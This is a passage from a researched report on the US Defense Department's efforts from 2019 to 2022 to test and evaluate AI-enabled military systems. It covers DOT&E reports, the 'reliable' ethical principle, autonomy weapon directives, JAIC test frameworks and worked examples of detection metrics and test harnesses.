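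This passage is often more about cybersecurity than AI. As a solution, Behler proposed a "cyber" research center spread across several universities, whose experts the department could call on when needed. He gave no staffing figures. DOT&E already had some access to the expertise through IDA, its primary research center, where researchers had published several studies on testing autonomy. But a few specialists at an outside institute could not staff every service's test agency.

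Behler reported that 62 percent of test plans in fiscal 2020 noted limits on cybersecurity testing, and that over several years cyber flaws had been the office's most common reason for judging a system less than fully survivable. He gave no comparable figures for AI. The office probably paid more attention to cybersecurity largely because it had years of test results showing cyber problems, while its warnings about AI were mostly predictions.

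The report also described delays to a simulator. This matters for AI because testers usually turned to simulation when there were more situations than anyone could test. The F-35 fighter needed the Joint Simulation Environment, in which pilots fly against modern threats that no range can reproduce in realistic numbers. In the fiscal 2019 report, Behler expected it to open in summer 2020. A year later it was more than three years behind schedule, and 64 test missions were on hold until it opened.

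The F-35 was also due to get new software every six months. Behler doubted that the test plans would collect enough flight data to keep the simulator valid for each release. A learned component would pose the same problem, and more often if engineers retrained it monthly. In the introduction to the fiscal 2021 report, DOT&E said that some recent live tests had "diverged significantly" from what simulations had predicted.

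### The plan of January 2021

In January 2021 the office released a Science and Technology Strategic Plan, which it called a basic blueprint for operational testing over the next five years. The plan focused on software and cybersecurity, next-generation test capabilities, closer links between the stages of testing, digital tools, and the workforce. AI fell mainly under next-generation test capabilities. DOT&E later described the plan as the start of the work that led to its current strategy.

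In the plan, the office worried about systems "producing different results, during each test run". Of the four senses of nondeterminism, randomness when the model runs fits this best. But learning between runs could also explain different results, and so could sensitivity to small changes, since two runs on a real range are never exactly alike.

Sandra Hobson, a deputy director of the office, described what testing such systems would require in a talk on December 1, 2021. Hobson (2021), in *How is T&E Transforming to Adequately Assess DOD Systems*, listed these needs under the plan's heading of next-generation capabilities:

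- "virtual ranges", which connect real hardware or software to a detailed simulation
- "cognitive instrumentation", which records a system's behavior in enough detail to play it back
- management of data over a system's whole life, including protection against "data poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from
- simulation, automated testing and data analysis for "complex/stochastic behaviors"

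The playback would let testers separate sensitivity from randomness. Hobson's slides mentioned both systems that learn over time and stochastic systems, but did not discuss how their tests should differ or give a budget or deadline for any of the four items. At that stage the office had stated what it needed, but not in enough detail for a program manager to write a test plan.

### The chief scientist's analysis, July 2021

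The fullest explanation from inside the office came from its chief scientist, Zacharias, in a presentation on July 28, 2021. He argued that current methods "don't deal well with changing systems under test". He expected autonomous systems to change through training, their own experience, and what he called fleet learning, in which a lesson one vehicle learns spreads to the others.

Zacharias also expected the way troops use these systems to change. Normally the military first decides how it will fight, then looks for gaps and develops technology to fill them. He thought capable autonomous systems would lead to new ways of fighting, so the tactics, the system and the tests would all develop at once. This would be especially awkward for operational testers, because the mission they test against would still be changing during the test.

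Zacharias's second complaint was that developers built in little or no instrumentation. Without a record of what a robot vehicle's software perceived and decided, a tester who sees it stop in the road can't tell whether it detected a child, a shadow or nothing. He wanted developers to include sensors and "explainers" that would expose this reasoning. Because engineers have to design such equipment in from the start, he also wanted testers to have a say in requirements and design, long before a formal operational test.

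Certification, the official approval of a system for use, was another bottleneck. Zacharias described current methods as "predominantly manual, subjective, specialized". A few experts reading documents can keep up with a system that changes every few years, but they can hardly keep up with one that changes every month. He recommended supplementing expert judgment with formal assurance arguments, which set out the reasons and evidence for believing a system is acceptable for a stated use.

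Zacharias was also cautious about run-time monitors, which some industry experts RAND interviewed had preferred to verification in advance. A monitor that decides when an autonomous system is behaving dangerously also has to be tested. He called this "homunculi all the way up", a joke about little men inside the head who each need a smaller one to supervise them. The objection is strongest when the monitor is as complicated as the system it checks. A monitor that only checks whether an aircraft is above a minimum altitude is much easier to test than the software flying the aircraft.

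Attackers add to the testing burden. Zacharias pointed out that an ordinary cyberattack could be tuned to slightly distort a system's perception or decisions without shutting anything down. An opponent might also poison the training data before the system is fielded or feed it misleading inputs afterward. Cyber testers who only checked whether a system stayed online could miss all of these attacks.

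Some of his recommendations would have changed how the department organizes testing, with shorter cycles and fewer barriers between contractor, developmental and operational tests, "while preserving legal firewalls". Behler had made a similar case for all equipment, estimating that combining tests could cut the time to field major weapons by as much as 40 percent. But combining tests could compromise the independence that gives DOT&E's opinion its weight, because operational testers who help design a system's instruments and requirements may later have to report that the system doesn't work.

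According to the last slide before the backup material, test plans containing "partial autonomy" in individual components were "now coming through the office", and Zacharias expected the trend to accelerate. He did not say how many plans there were or name the systems. DOT&E was still working on interim guidelines for such plans, so the staff who reviewed them evidently had no finished guidelines to apply. Two and a half years earlier, Behler had reported that standards for autonomous weapons were in development.

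Those plans probably did not involve Zacharias's hardest problems, which largely concerned systems that keep learning in use. The RAND team had placed such systems in the distant future. A component with limited autonomy and a frozen model is much easier to test. The office could have written rules for that case first, such as requiring developers to record the model's inputs and report every retraining.

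### Fiscal 2021, and the Army's reply

DOT&E gave AI its own heading in the *Test and Evaluation Resources* chapter for fiscal 2021. The section has fewer than 200 words. The sections on cybersecurity and space are shorter, but they refer readers to a restricted edition for details, and the AI section does not.

The office repeated the familiar difficulties of untested scenarios and changing designs, and added that it could be hard to define success "in the first place". It also raised a new concern, that ethical objections to lethal decisions might keep the military from using a system at all if testing could not establish "exceptionally high confidence" in its behavior. Yet DOT&E called testing for compliance with ethical constraints "an open research issue".

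Elsewhere in the chapter, DOT&E cited electronic warfare systems that learn and adapt to the signals around them as an example of where the problem was emerging. The United States and its adversaries were both beginning to develop such systems. DOT&E also quantified the staff shortage, which Behler had not done in his warning a year earlier. The services' operational test agencies expected their workforce to stay largely constant from fiscal 2020 to 2028, with two exceptions, although new technologies including AI had increased the workload "dramatically".

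The common shortfalls in test plans that DOT&E reported for fiscal 2021 included poor plans for collecting data, simulations of doubtful validity, and limited resources. Problems with AI were not yet a standard finding, but each of these shortfalls would also spoil a test of a learned component.

The office also led a team that developed machine learning tools for analyzing network traffic, at the request of the department's chief information officer (Breaking Defense, 2022). In the fiscal 2021 introduction, staff suggested that AI might also help automate cybersecurity tests because there was too much testing for people to do alone. Both uses treated AI as a tool for testers and did not address how to test AI.

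The military departments could comment on the report before publication. In DOT&E's *Service Secretary Comments* (2022), the Secretary of the Army wrote on January 18 that for AI, machine learning and robotics, "we look forward to DOT&E level policy". The Army had its own interests here, since it argued in the same paragraph that the services should keep control of test capabilities for new technologies and leave policy to the Pentagon. But its wording suggests that it did not yet have such a policy from DOT&E. The Navy and Air Force replies did not mention AI.

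### A new division and a study of the ranges

In summer 2021 DOT&E reorganized and created a division for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which Hobson headed. Its job was to identify gaps in operational testing, help the services' test agencies solve problems, and write test policy. The office now had people working full time to prepare for new technology.

According to the fiscal 2021 introduction, the first guidance would cover subjects other than AI, including cybersecurity testing and the validation of simulations. Guidance on validating simulations would also help with AI. By October 2023 the office also had a Chief Learning and Artificial Intelligence Officer, the post Alexander listed as her own in *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (2023).

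At the end of fiscal 2020, the office also commissioned the National Academies to assess whether the department's ranges could support realistic operational testing between 2025 and 2035. After three years of visits, Behler's own "admittedly unscientific observation" was that most ranges dated from around the Second World War, had their last major updates in the 1980s, and had seen little work since.

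The National Academies divided the study in two. The first part, published in September 2021, covered the ranges' physical condition and capacity, along with their instruments, analytical tools and simulations. The second part, which was classified, bore more directly on AI. It was to cover how well the ranges could represent modern threats and handle advanced weapons, and Behler's list of subjects for it included autonomous systems and AI. In the fiscal 2021 report, DOT&E expected the second part in mid to late fiscal 2022.

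Inside Defense later reported that the test office had found no range ready to test fully autonomous or AI systems realistically, and that testers were turning to portable test kits instead. Because the finding concerned full autonomy, the ranges may still have been useful for testing a conventional vehicle with one learned component.

### Systems "built to change over time"

Guertin signed a new strategy in June 2022 and summarized it in the *Director's Introduction* to DOT&E's fiscal 2022 report. The fourth of its five aims was to "pioneer" the testing of systems "built to change over time". The others were to test the way the military fights, deliver working weapons faster, improve survivability, and build up the workforce. Guertin listed AI among the largest skills gaps.

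The fourth aim was broader than AI. Guertin wrote that even a seemingly simple change to a fielded system could alter its effectiveness, suitability, survivability or lethality, and could affect the other systems it works with. This applies to any software update, but he considered it especially important for systems that use AI, autonomy or machine learning.

Guertin wanted testers to "look right", toward the later years of a system's life, whereas the Q-53 radar's test procedure had centered on the production decision. He proposed a framework for judging the effect of each software improvement, and limits that would let the department monitor fielded systems continuously. Testers would also make more use of digital twins, computer models of particular systems. If a twin's results differed substantially from what happened in the field, he expected the office to examine the model and probably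 run a live test.

This was the most useful idea in the five reports for learned components, because it allowed for routine retraining. But a digital twin needs its own evidence of accuracy, which can take a long time to gather, as it did for the F-35's simulator. Guertin acknowledged that live tests would still be needed even with digital twins.

In *Test and Evaluation Resources* for fiscal 2022, DOT&E gave a longer list of what testing AI would require. It asked for "massive amounts" of data, better software tools, faster networks between test sites, and environments that mix real equipment with simulation. It also wanted updated range safety systems for live tests, particularly where crewed and uncrewed vehicles operate together. The Marine Corps test agency was the only one whose reported concerns included the infrastructure, tools and workforce for evaluating AI.

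The office gave no cost for this list. Congress had just provided an extra $798 million for test infrastructure, and DOT&E itemized sums for hypersonics, directed energy, space, targets and threat radars, but none for AI, although the separate budget line for AI test technology still existed. Press coverage also focused on other parts of the report. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Accelerate Weapons Testing Or … Fail?* (2023) opened with Guertin's call to test weapons faster and together with the systems they would work alongside.

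The strategy left the most difficult question for later. Guertin wrote that DOT&E would work with other testers "to determine how and when to test systems that have evolved substantially after fielding". At the end of 2022, DOT&E still had no rule on whether a fielded model needed another operational test after being retrained. Guertin expected to publish an implementation plan in fiscal 2023. DOT&E issued the plan in April 2023, and it emphasized continuous evaluation of AI (DOT&E 2023).

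## How "reliable" became a duty to test, 2019–2022

In February 2020, the department promised to test all its artificial intelligence, though DOT&E was still working out what it would need for such testing. The promise was made under "Reliable", one of five ethical principles. An outside committee had drafted that principle four months earlier, and the department changed several words before adopting it.

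### The board's draft

The Defense Innovation Board is a committee of outside advisers, chaired at the time by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In July 2018 the department asked it to propose principles for the ethical use of AI. Over 15 months the board held two public listening sessions and three expert roundtables, collected almost 200 pages of public comments, and had more than 20 senior officers and officials cross-examine a draft. It presented its proposal, *AI Principles*, in October 2019. The proposal was not binding, because the board only advised the department.

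The Defense Innovation Board wanted military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Its longer explanation, the *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, described reliable systems as those that "appropriately, safely, and robustly act within their domain". The board thought AI should go through testing and verification like any other equipment. But it conceded that traditional techniques were insufficient for some learning systems, partly because it is so hard to define where they will be used, and that even frozen models needed new techniques. It wrote that adequate testing of several AI systems layered together "may in fact be impossible".

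Three of the board's twelve recommendations dealt with measurement. The board asked the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to explore benchmarks for AI performance, including comparisons with people. It wanted the developmental test office to lead efforts to use or improve existing TEVV procedures and build new infrastructure where those fell short. It also recommended that the JAIC sort the department's uses of AI by risk, so that mature, low-risk uses could proceed quickly and the rest would get more scrutiny.

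The board had also asked MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, for a quick assessment of the department's AI testing. MITRE reported in an appendix that the department lacked tools for validating machine learning models. The Test Resource Management Center had begun to develop some from the proof-of-concept stage onward, but MITRE found no office under the Secretary with a program for the basic research that comes before that stage. MITRE did not survey the services' own work. Commercial methods would help only in part. Web companies often test a new model by giving it to some users and comparing results, but MITRE pointed out that doing this with troops would expose them to unnecessary risk.

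### What the department changed

Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted the five principles in a memorandum dated February 21, 2020. The Defense Department published them three days later in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

| | Board's proposal, October 2019 | Adopted principle, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Force | "should" | "will" |
| Limits | "explicit, well-defined domain of use" | "explicit, well-defined uses" |
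| Qualities | "safety, security, and robustness" | "safety, security, and effectiveness" |
| Duty | "tested and assured" | "subject to testing and assurance" |
| Duration | "entire life cycle" | "entire life-cycles" |

"Will" turned advice into a commitment. The announcement did not explain the other changes, and they are harder to interpret.

A domain of use includes conditions as well as a task. For the imaginary component that labels radar tracks, the domain might be labeling single shots within certain ranges and away from airfields, while a "use" could be just "label incoming projectiles". A careful program manager can still include the conditions when defining a use, but the board's wording made the need for them clearer.

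For a learned component, robustness means continuing to work when inputs are unfamiliar, noisy or altered by an enemy. The department replaced "robustness" in the principle with "effectiveness", which already had a settled meaning among operational testers. This tied the principle to something DOT&E reports on. It also removed the word that addressed the weakness RAND's researchers had called brittleness. An effectiveness trial against a realistic opponent would expose some of that weakness, but an easier trial could miss it.

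"Tested and assured" implies that a system passed its tests, while "subject to testing" requires only that it be tested. Read literally, the adopted wording would let the department field a system that tested poorly, much as the Army put the Q-53 into full production even though it had missed a reliability requirement. The word "assurance" counts against this reading, because a failed test provides no assurance.

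The announcement contained no decision on the board's twelve recommendations. It made the JAIC the focal point for coordinating the principles across the department. That role gave the JAIC less authority than DOT&E, which can reject a test plan.

### What a tester would have to produce

Suppose a program office wants to field the radar-track component and asks its testers to show that it is "reliable" in the adopted sense.

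Before running any trials, the testers would need a written definition of the intended use, covering the kinds of projectile, the radar's mode, the ranges, the terrain and weather, and who acts on the label. The program office and the gunners would write most of this, but the testers would have to check that it was specific enough to draw a sample from. If the definition included sites near airfields, some trials would have to take place there, and crews would have to know if it excluded them. For the same reason, the board wanted developers to state their assumptions about the surroundings, the sensors, the data and the algorithm.

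Safety, security and effectiveness each need their own evidence. For safety, the testers would list the harm each kind of wrong label could do and estimate how often it would happen. A wrong label might, for instance, lead gunners who rely on it to fire back at the wrong place. For security, they would report what happened when a team of mock attackers corrupted the training data, disguised a projectile's radar return or tried to reconstruct the training examples from the model. For effectiveness, they would need a trial with soldiers, because a component that labels 99 percent of held-out tracks correctly doesn't help a crew if the label appears after the shell has landed.

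Assurance is justified confidence about what will happen after the trials, so besides recording test results, the testers would have to write an argument connecting those results to later performance. They would have to explain why the trials represent the defined use, show that the fielded model is the one they tested, and list the remaining gaps. The department did not define "assurance" in the principle, but this is close to what Zacharias recommended in 2021.

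The life-cycle clause extends all of this past fielding. The testers would need a baseline from before fielding, logs of the component's inputs and labels in service, fresh results for every retrained version, and a rule for when to withdraw the component. The board noted that storing data would be hard on small systems at the front, which have little room or power for it. It suggested automatically testing hypothetical cases on systems that keep learning, and keeping a history of the answers. Replaying the same 1,000 tracks every week would reveal a change in how the component labels those tracks, though not necessarily in how it labels others.

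### No number, no confidence level, no name

The principle keeps the stated conditions from the engineer's definition of reliability but omits the probability. A component that labels 70 percent of tracks correctly could therefore satisfy the principle if someone had defined its use and tested it, while one that labels 99.99 percent correctly would not satisfy it without that definition and testing.

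The department also went on using the word in the engineer's sense. Under Instruction 5000.89, its test policy from November 2020, test plans have to show how a program will divide its top-level reliability requirement among components, which may include software. Suppose a radar must handle 95 percent of shots correctly, and its receiver and its display each work 99 percent of the time. If all three parts must work and they fail independently, the labeling component has to be right at least

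0.95 / (0.99 × 0.99) = 0.969

of the time. A learned component can therefore have an ordinary reliability requirement, once somebody decides that a wrong label counts as a failure.

The principle doesn't specify how much testing is enough. One program might stop after 29 failure-free trials and another after 2,995, and both could call their systems tested.

It also does not name anyone who accepts the risk that remains after testing. Under the "Responsible" principle, "DoD personnel" remain responsible for AI, a term that could cover almost anyone in the department. In a major program, the official who makes the production decision in effect accepts that risk, but a small software tool may have no such official.

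There are good reasons to leave these choices to each program. The department never set one reliability figure for all its radars, and the 185 hours between aborts applied only to the Q-53. The AI principles had to cover software for predicting kidney disease and managing supply fraud as well as weapons. A single threshold could either block useful office tools or be recklessly loose for weapons. The board argued that the level of assurance should depend on the mission, and that where no life, well-being or property was at risk, "perhaps less or even no assurance is required". This is in tension with its own proposal that all AI systems be tested and assured. The benchmarks the board recommended also did not exist yet, so any department-wide number in 2020 would have been a guess.

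The drawback is that the office that wants to field a system also has a large say in how good it must be. A weakness that no requirement covers can go unfixed, as the Q-53's trouble with mortar volleys did at first. Two programs can also report that their AI is reliable and mean very different things, which doesn't help a commander who receives both systems. A reviewer can easily show that a program did no testing but would struggle to show that it did too little. The department could have avoided much of this, without choosing any numbers itself, by requiring every program to record its threshold, its confidence level and the name of the official who accepted the remaining risk.

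### Documents meant to carry the duty

A one-sentence principle needs more detailed rules behind it. Four documents could have supplied them by the end of 2022.

| Document | Who had to follow it | Treatment of learned components |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2012 text | Everyone in the department who develops, tests or uses autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons | Covers them in such weapons without mentioning them |
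| Instruction 5000.89, 2020 | Major programs and others on the test oversight list; "best practice" for the rest | Covers them without mentioning them |
| Defense Innovation Unit guidelines, 2021 | Companies and officials in the unit's own AI projects | Written for AI |
| Responsible AI pathway, 2022 | A strategy for the whole department; a condition for AI in autonomous weapons from January 2023 | Written for AI |

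The binding rules on testing either predated the "reliable" principle or did not mention it, and the documents written to carry out the principle were less binding.

### Autonomous weapons

The strictest rules were in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which remained in force with minor changes until January 2023. It applied to weapons that select and engage targets without further human action, and to "semi-autonomous" weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. It did not apply to unarmed drones, so it would not normally have covered a model that flags trucks in their video for an analyst.

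Under the directive, the services had to put these weapons through rigorous verification and validation and realistic developmental and operational tests, including analysis of emergent behavior. After the initial operational test, they had to test any further change, which clearly includes retraining, to make sure it had not degraded critical safety features.

The directive was less clear on how much testing a change required. It called for a regression test, which checks whether a software change has broken something that used to work. The test also had to identify new "operating states" and changes in the "state transition matrix", a table of which states can follow which. A defensive gun, for instance, might have four states: searching, tracking, firing and safe. Its matrix would show that it can never go straight from searching to firing. If a programmer adds a fifth state or permits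 a new transition, engineers can see the change in the table, and DOT&E can order a new operational test of the whole system.

Suppose engineers retrain a model that decides whether a tracked object is a missile. The gun still has the same four states and transitions, but it may fire at different objects. The directive defined an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". If a model's parameters are part of that status, every retraining creates a new state, and the service has to run integrated tests on it. Otherwise, retraining may not create any new states. The directive did not mention AI or learning, so it didn't help testers choose between these readings.

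DOT&E was supposed to fill such gaps, since the 2012 directive had made it responsible for overseeing the development of operational test standards for these weapons, including standards for changes made after the initial test. Ten years later, Guertin was still planning to work out how and when to retest systems that change.

The directive came closer than the AI principle to naming who accepts the risk. Some autonomous weapons needed approval from the Under Secretary for Policy, the acquisition chief and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, once before formal development and again before fielding. Exemptions included semi-autonomous weapons and supervised defenses against sudden attacks on crewed bases and vehicles. Before development, the three officials had to confirm there were plans to establish the weapon's reliability "to a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences"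 of an unintended attack. They had to judge what was sufficient themselves, without a numerical threshold. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary could waive all of this review except the legal part.

### The general test instruction

The department issued Instruction 5000.89 nine months after it adopted the AI principles. Behler signed it with Michael Kratsios, the acting Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The instruction does not mention artificial intelligence, machine learning, autonomy or the principles.

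Several of its general rules suit learned components anyway. Software programs need a test strategy that covers automated testing and data sent back by systems in use, and their managers must continuously monitor running software. That monitoring could supply the service logs that the life-cycle clause calls for. After a system reaches the field, the services' operational test agencies must test alterations that "materially change system performance". This rule is circular for a retrained model, because nobody knows whether its performance has materially changed until someone tests it.

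The instruction was only a best practice for programs that were neither major nor on the oversight list, and a lot of early AI was likely to be in small projects of this kind. DOT&E could bring important AI projects under the binding rules by adding them to the list, which it could do at any time, for example because Congress or the department took a strong interest in them. The services could also adopt the instruction as their own policy, as the Air Force did in a December 2021 supplement.

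The department had planned more detailed guides to go with its test policy. In August 2022, DOT&E still listed the guide on testing autonomy as "currently in development".

### Worksheets and a pathway

The Defense Innovation Unit, which awards prototype contracts to commercial technology companies, began turning the principles into a working procedure in March 2020 and released its Responsible AI Guidelines in November 2021. The unit's *RAI Guidelines 2022 in Review* describes them as worksheets of questions that vendors, their military partners and the unit's program managers must address when planning, developing and deploying a system. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021) quoted a spokesperson who called them "highly prescriptive and rooted in action".

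The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) required its guidelines only for its own projects. Jared Dunnmon, the unit's technical director for AI, told Federal News Network that they were aimed "at DIU specifically", though he hoped others would adopt them. A worksheet can make a team answer a question, but unlike a test standard, it leaves the team to decide whether the answer is good enough.

A question can still lead to a better test. The newsletter article *Ethics for an Automated Army* describes a case study in which the guidelines helped a team realize that its x-ray software could deny critical care to patients with certain rare conditions. The team then tested the model on rare classes of images. Average accuracy could easily have hidden the problem. If one image in 200 shows a rare condition, a model that misses every such case can still be right 99.5 percent of the time. This is a single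 example, but it involved a real learned component, and the existing rules would not have specified the test that the team added.

Meanwhile, the department's leaders wanted rules for everyone. In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary told officials to "develop tools, policies, processes, systems, and guidance" to make AI comply with the principles, according to slides by Carnegie Mellon University (2022). The university's Software Engineering Institute had helped to write the Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines. The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway followed in June 2022. It defines "robust AI", using a word that the department had dropped from the "reliable" principle.

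The pathway gained more force when the Department of Defense rewrote Directive 3000.09 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), effective that January. AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons now had to be consistent with both the principles and the pathway, and testers had to verify that it was robust. The directive also addressed retraining more directly. Testers had to confirm that engineers could rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data, and the services had to watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that called for more testing. An approved autonomous weapon needed a new senior review if its algorithms changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covered it.

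The same directive shows that much remained undone at the end of 2022. It required the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee work to set "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. It also required the under secretary and the head of the CDAO to "formulate concrete, testable requirements" for carrying out the principles and the pathway. The department set no deadline for either task.

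## The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's testing process, 2019–2021

The JAIC could not reject another office's test plan, but it had its own AI products and a test group that had to work out how to test them. Yevgeniya "Jane" Pinelis, a statistician, ran the group. She came from directing developmental testing of the models at Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to find objects in drone video with machine learning, according to AIAA's *Yevgeniya "Jane" Pinelis*.

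In May 2020 the JAIC wrote that Pinelis's group performed "algorithm, system, and operational testing on every AI product". It was also looking for more testers. The group also had to find measurements for the ethical principles, which included "reliable". That August, according to ExecutiveGov, Pinelis called this a challenge because ethical requirements are "very qualitative" and testers need something they can count.

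By February 2021 the JAIC was moving away from building products and toward preparing the rest of the department to use AI, according to Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence*. The group now had to write down its methods for testers elsewhere, and it had to persuade them because it had no authority over them. The JAIC also set up a community of interest on AI testing, which the National Academies later credited with improving testing resources.

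### "Fast enough and better"

The fullest public account of the group's methods is *Progress in Test and Evaluation of AI-enabled Systems in the DoD* (Pinelis, 2021), a set of slides from October 29, 2021. Pinelis called testing "an opportunity for asymmetric advantage", meaning a strength that a rival can't easily match. She wrote that the department did not need to be the fastest and should develop AI "fast enough and better".

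Her slides did not explain why, but the likely reasoning is that a country gains little by fielding a system first if the system fails in combat or if its troops stop trusting it and switch it off. The United States already had test ranges, professional test agencies and an independent office to check their work. If it could adapt these to AI, it might field fewer bad systems than a rival that rushed.

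The argument depends on what speed counts as fast enough, but Pinelis gave no figure, nor any evidence of how well other countries test. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, later supported part of her case in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He thought nobody in the world was better at testing than the American military services, but he feared that competition with China would push the department to field AI before it was ready and leave that advantage unused.

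Pinelis also gave a timeline for the department's testing methods. Around 2016, it had high-level theory and "boutique solutions", each made for a single project. By about 2019, it had concrete frameworks and research that applied to more than one project. She expected these methods to be spreading across the whole department by late 2023, two years after the talk.

Ten months later, the slides *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (Elliott, 2022) still put department-wide use two years away, which moved the date to August 2024. Jon Elliott was Pinelis's successor and headed testing at the CDAO, which had succeeded the JAIC. He closed by asking his audience how programs with AI were testing and which metrics they should use, so the CDAO apparently did not yet know what many of them did. Shanahan later said the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" for testing AI. Pinelis may have meant the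 dates only as a rough guide, and she named no measure of whether the methods had spread.

The frameworks were the most developed part of Pinelis's program in 2021. She described them as guidance that would let non-experts make "reasonable first passes" at a test plan, a practical response to the shortage of skilled staff that DOT&E kept reporting. The CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) later quantified the same aim as getting testers without AI training to an "~80-90% solution". The danger is that a busy program office will treat the first pass as the finished plan.

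Testers first examined the model alone, then its integration into a larger system, then how people used it, and finally how it performed in a realistic mission. Each program could scale each step to its needs, so the process could be used for both a records tool and a weapon. But like the "reliable" principle, it let each program decide how much to test.

### Testing the model

An invented example illustrates all four steps. Suppose a company offers the department a model that detects vehicles in drone video. Testers hold back 10,000 labeled frames that the company has never seen. Of these, 1,000 contain one vehicle each and 9,000 contain none. The model finds 900 of the 1,000 vehicles and raises 100 false alarms in the empty frames. Its recall is 900/1,000, or 90 percent. Its precision is also 90 percent, because 900 of its 1,000 alerts are correct.

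The unit that wants the model watches a remote road, where only 100 frames in 10,000 show a vehicle. If the model detects vehicles at the same rate as in the test, it finds 90 of them. Its false-alarm rate in the test was 100 in 9,000, or 1.1 percent, and at that rate the 9,900 empty frames produce 110 false alarms. Only 90 of the model's 200 detections are now correct, a precision of 45 percent.

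In general, if *r* is the recall, *f* the false-alarm rate on empty frames and *p* the share of frames with a vehicle,

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

| Frames with a vehicle, per 10,000 | Vehicles found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 500 | 450 | 106 | 81% |
| 100 | 90 | 110 | 45% |
| 10 | 9 | 111 | 7.5% |

As with the pictures of missile launchers, precision depends on how common the targets are. It is safer to report the recall and the false-alarm rate, and to calculate the precision for each place where a unit wants to use the model. Distribution shift may also change the recall and the false-alarm rate, and testers can measure by how much only with labeled frames from the road.

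To get back to 90 percent precision on the remote road without missing more vehicles, the company would have to cut false alarms from 110 to 10. Testers would need 2,965 independent empty frames without a false alarm to show this reduction with 95 percent confidence, according to the zero-failure formula. The company could also raise the score required for an alert, but the model would then miss more vehicles.

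By August 2022 the CDAO's tools for this step covered not only precision and recall but also speed, deliberate attacks, altered data, errors in the labels, bias in the data set and confidence calibration, according to Elliott. A model is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the alerts it scores at 80 percent are correct. The change of mix also spoils calibration, even if the model works just as it did in the test. If 90 percent of the alerts with a given score are correct in the test set, only 45 percent are correct on the remote road, because empty frames outnumber vehicles by 99 to 1 there instead of 9 to 1. An analyst who reads "90%" on the screen would therefore think an alert twice as likely to be correct as it is.

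### The test harness

A test harness automates most of this step. It feeds the frames to the model one by one, collects the answers, compares them with the hidden labels and computes the scores. The vendor supplies a model that accepts frames and returns detections in an agreed format, so testers can run several companies' models on the same data without seeing their code. When engineers retrain a model, the harness can repeat the whole test.

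A test also needs a rule for what counts as finding a vehicle. Detectors usually draw a box around each object, and a common rule divides the area shared by the model's box and the labeled box by the total area the two boxes cover. Suppose the labeled box is 40 pixels wide and 20 high, and the model draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The shared area is 600 pixels and the total is 1,000, so the score is 0.6. That is a hit if the test harness requires 0.5 and a miss if it requires 0.75. An analyst who only wants to know that a truck is there would accept the looser rule, but software that computes the truck's position might need the stricter one.

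Repeated testing on the same frames can make a model look better than it is. If the company submitted 20 versions of its model, each with a true recall of 90 percent and errors independent of the others', the best score on 1,000 vehicles would average nearly 92 percent by chance alone. The bias can be larger if the company sees its scores each time and adjusts the model to raise them. Testers can limit the bias by restricting submissions or by keeping a second set of frames for the final decision.

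The JAIC bought its first known test harness for its logistics projects. The JAIC said in May 2020 that the software measured the accuracy of vendors' models on representative data, and that the results supported recommendations on which models to field. The harness ran on the Joint Common Foundation, the JAIC's cloud platform for AI developers. The JAIC planned to extend the harness to other projects and eventually to testers throughout the department.

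The platform was unfinished. That October the General Services Administration, which was helping the JAIC build it, was still "working towards delivering" the platform's development and testing environments (GSA, 2020). The early harness was therefore partly a trial of the platform, and the JAIC called it a chance to learn how to upload, store and update test software there.

By October 2021 Pinelis listed the JAIC's harness partners as the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the research laboratories of the Army and Air Force, and the Test Resource Management Center. The following August Elliott described two harnesses by name:

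| | Themis | VORTEX |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | MORSE Corp, a defense contractor | Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory |
| Known use | Detecting objects in drone and other video, and outlining regions in images | Several Defense Department programs that analyze video |
| Main features | Treats models as closed boxes; vendors can submit models and check results | Handles streaming video; testers can add their own processing steps |
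| Availability | Built to run in varied computing environments | Through the department's shared software repositories |

Both harnesses mainly served video models, so neither is clearly the one that the JAIC bought for logistics from a supplier it did not name. Elliott did not say how many models were tested or how they scored, and did not mention a case in which a poor score had kept a model out of service. Programs used the harnesses, but how much they influenced decisions is unknown.

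No single harness became the standard for everyone. In *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024), Freeman, Adams and colleagues reported to DOT&E on work toward another one. In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit was asking companies for a harness that could test any contractor's AI, according to Military Times (*Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, 2026).

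### Putting the model into a system

A good score in a test harness shows only that a model works with clean files on a testing computer. On a drone, the model has to handle video from a real camera, share a processor with other software, and send its detections to someone else's map. Pinelis divided integration testing into five qualities, which are applied to the invented detector in the last column below.

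| Quality | Meaning in the JAIC framework | A test of the vehicle detector |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | The system can do the work it is for | Fly over parked trucks and see whether alerts reach the analyst's screen |
| Reliability | The probability of performing correctly for a set time | Run the full system for many hours and count the crashes |
| Interoperability | It can exchange data with systems from other makers | Send detections to the Army's and the Air Force's map software and compare the positions |
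| Compatibility | It can share an environment with other applications | Run the detector while the same processor records and compresses video |
| Security | Its weaknesses and how attackers could exploit them | Have a team try to alter the model, the video or the alerts |

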